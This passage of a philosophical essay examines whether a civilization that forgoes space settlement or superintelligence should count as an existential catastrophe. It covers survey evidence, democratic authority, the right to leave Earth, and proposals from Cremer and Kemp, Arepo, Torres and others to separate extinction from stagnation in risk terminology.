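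A better test would compare three other outcomes: (1) people settle many star systems and live well, (2) people live equally well on Earth for a billion years, and (3) everyone dies painlessly tomorrow. On the total view with linear value, the difference between the first two is vastly greater than the difference between the last two. Most people would probably judge the second difference to be greater, but the 2019 experiments did not test this.

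Polls about current policy are more relevant but do not settle the matter. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 11 per cent of American adults said that sending astronauts to Mars should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 60 per cent for monitoring asteroids that might hit Earth. But someone can give Mars a low priority now without wanting humanity to stay away forever. The 2025 poll in which 30 per cent of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed was about permanent renunciation, but many of those respondents may have been thinking of the danger and not of a world in which the technology is safe.

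### What an unpopular value can justify

A survey can show that few people hold a value, but not that the value is mistaken. For much of history, most people accepted slavery. Cremer and Kemp say that whether a view is representative does not determine whether it is right. They argue that relying on one unusual view is dangerous when nobody knows which view is correct and everyone will have to live with the results.

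Cremer and Kemp also believe that democratic groups make better decisions. Their original paper cites a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. But everyone in that model agrees on which solutions are better and differs only in how to search for them. The model may therefore help people decide how to prevent a pandemic, but it can't help them decide whether a settled galaxy is better than a contented Earth, because there they disagree about what counts as better.

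Democratic decisions need not favour staying on Earth, either. Bostrom thinks it plausible that, after reasonable deliberation, most people would support efforts to reduce existential risk. The 2019 experiments offer some support for this in the case of extinction, since participants who read a short reminder of the long-term consequences were about twice as likely as others to find extinction uniquely bad. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to do so, though this is only a correlation. A citizens' assembly might also want space settlement, or it might decide that people who want it have their priorities wrong, but the case for asking people holds either way.

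The democratic argument is therefore more about authority than about value. Supporters of the total view could be right that a permanent relinquishment would lose most of what matters, even if hardly anyone accepts their view. But being right would not automatically entitle them to take risks on everyone's behalf. They would have to persuade other people, and defining relinquishment as an existential catastrophe does little to achieve that.

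### The counter-charge

Opponents of expansion can impose their values too. A universal relinquishment has to include people who would have chosen differently. In a population of a billion, if one person in 100,000 wanted to leave Earth, that would be 10,000 people, enough to found a settlement. Permanently stopping them would impose one idea of a good life on everyone.

Letting people settle space seems more tolerant than forbidding it, because those who prefer Earth can stay. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single community would be best for everybody, and that utopia might be a framework in which people can found different communities and leave those they dislike. Space would offer plenty of room for this. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, and it would be strange if a majority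 could deny everyone a similar right to leave Earth merely because it preferred a quiet life.

A majority may have a better reason to restrict settlement if Deudney is right that independent colonies could threaten Earth. Leaving could then endanger the people who stay, and they may demand safeguards or a long delay. The danger would not justify a ban if it could be controlled.

The counter-charge is weakest for superintelligence. One community cannot build a superintelligence and keep all its effects to itself, because a system powerful enough to transform that community could probably transform its neighbours, with or without their consent. People who want to build one would therefore impose at least as much on others as people who want to stop them. A ban would still deprive some people of possible cures, so there may be no neutral choice. People who use less powerful technologies can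 often live alongside people who reject them. The Amish can live without cars while their neighbours drive, although they do not entirely choose their exposure to traffic noise and danger.

Nobody in the four test civilizations wants to leave at first, so the founders impose nothing on each other. But an opponent of expansion who values freedom has to hope that none, or almost none, of the founders' descendants ever want to leave.

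### Separating extinction from stagnation

Cremer and Kemp would divide the field into four subjects. *Extinction ethics* is the study of whether and why human extinction would be bad. *Existential ethics* is the study of which forms of society are good, now and in the distant future. The study of *catastrophic risks* covers what could cause global disasters, and the study of *extinction risks* covers what could kill everyone. A contented civilization without advanced technology would be a subject for existential ethics, unless its way of life made it more likely to die out.

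This would prevent some misunderstandings. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it includes collapse and dystopia. Separate figures would let people who reject Ord's idea of potential still use his estimate of how likely everyone is to die. As Cremer and Kemp accept, the separation cannot be complete, because researchers need values to decide which risks deserve money and which sacrifices are acceptable. Torres's example of a kindly successor species also shows that "extinction" needs some interpretation before anyone can say whether it is worth preventing.

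A simpler proposal from within effective altruism groups extinction with unrecoverable collapse, because almost every moral theory opposes both. It puts plateauing and flawed realization in a separate group, because how bad they are depends much more on a person's values. This division would fit the Earth-only civilization well but the farming civilization less well, since the farming civilization's high child mortality is bad on nearly every theory even though nothing has collapsed against its people's will.

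Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, makes this criticism despite strongly favouring ethics of the total-view kind. Arepo finds it "needlessly biasing" to call a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies an existential catastrophe. The usage oddly implies that if everyone freely adopted a different view of population ethics and therefore stayed on Earth, their change of opinion would itself be the catastrophe. Arepo would rather estimate how much each event changes the expected value of the future than sort events into catastrophes and everything else.

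Using expected values avoids an arbitrary threshold, but the numbers depend on the same disputed judgement. Someone who accepts the total view will still assign the Earth-only civilization a tiny fraction of the possible value. The advantage is that others can see this assumption and replace it with their own.

Torres proposed defining the catastrophe by what it does to the present population or to any future population "that we care about". This definition covers both cases, the kindly successors and the murderous upload. It would also give different answers for different people, because a transhumanist may care about future posthumans whom an environmentalist would rather not create. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 essays, *Better Futures*, separate whether humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does. With that distinction, one can praise a civilization for its safety and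 still argue that it could have achieved far more.

Changing the terms would also have practical effects. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who work on policy for AI or biotechnology. One thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders and suggested the phrase "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped to be able to mention existential risk to a general within a few years without being taken for a survivalist. Officials who already find extinction far-fetched are unlikely to become more receptive if they learn that the same term covers a future in which humanity lives happily on Earth for a billion years.

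Bostrom's classification already includes a less dramatic term for the 2010 civilization, "plateauing", which means that progress levelled off and leaves open whether it should have continued. "Stagnation" is less neutral, since few people would use it for a way of life they admired.
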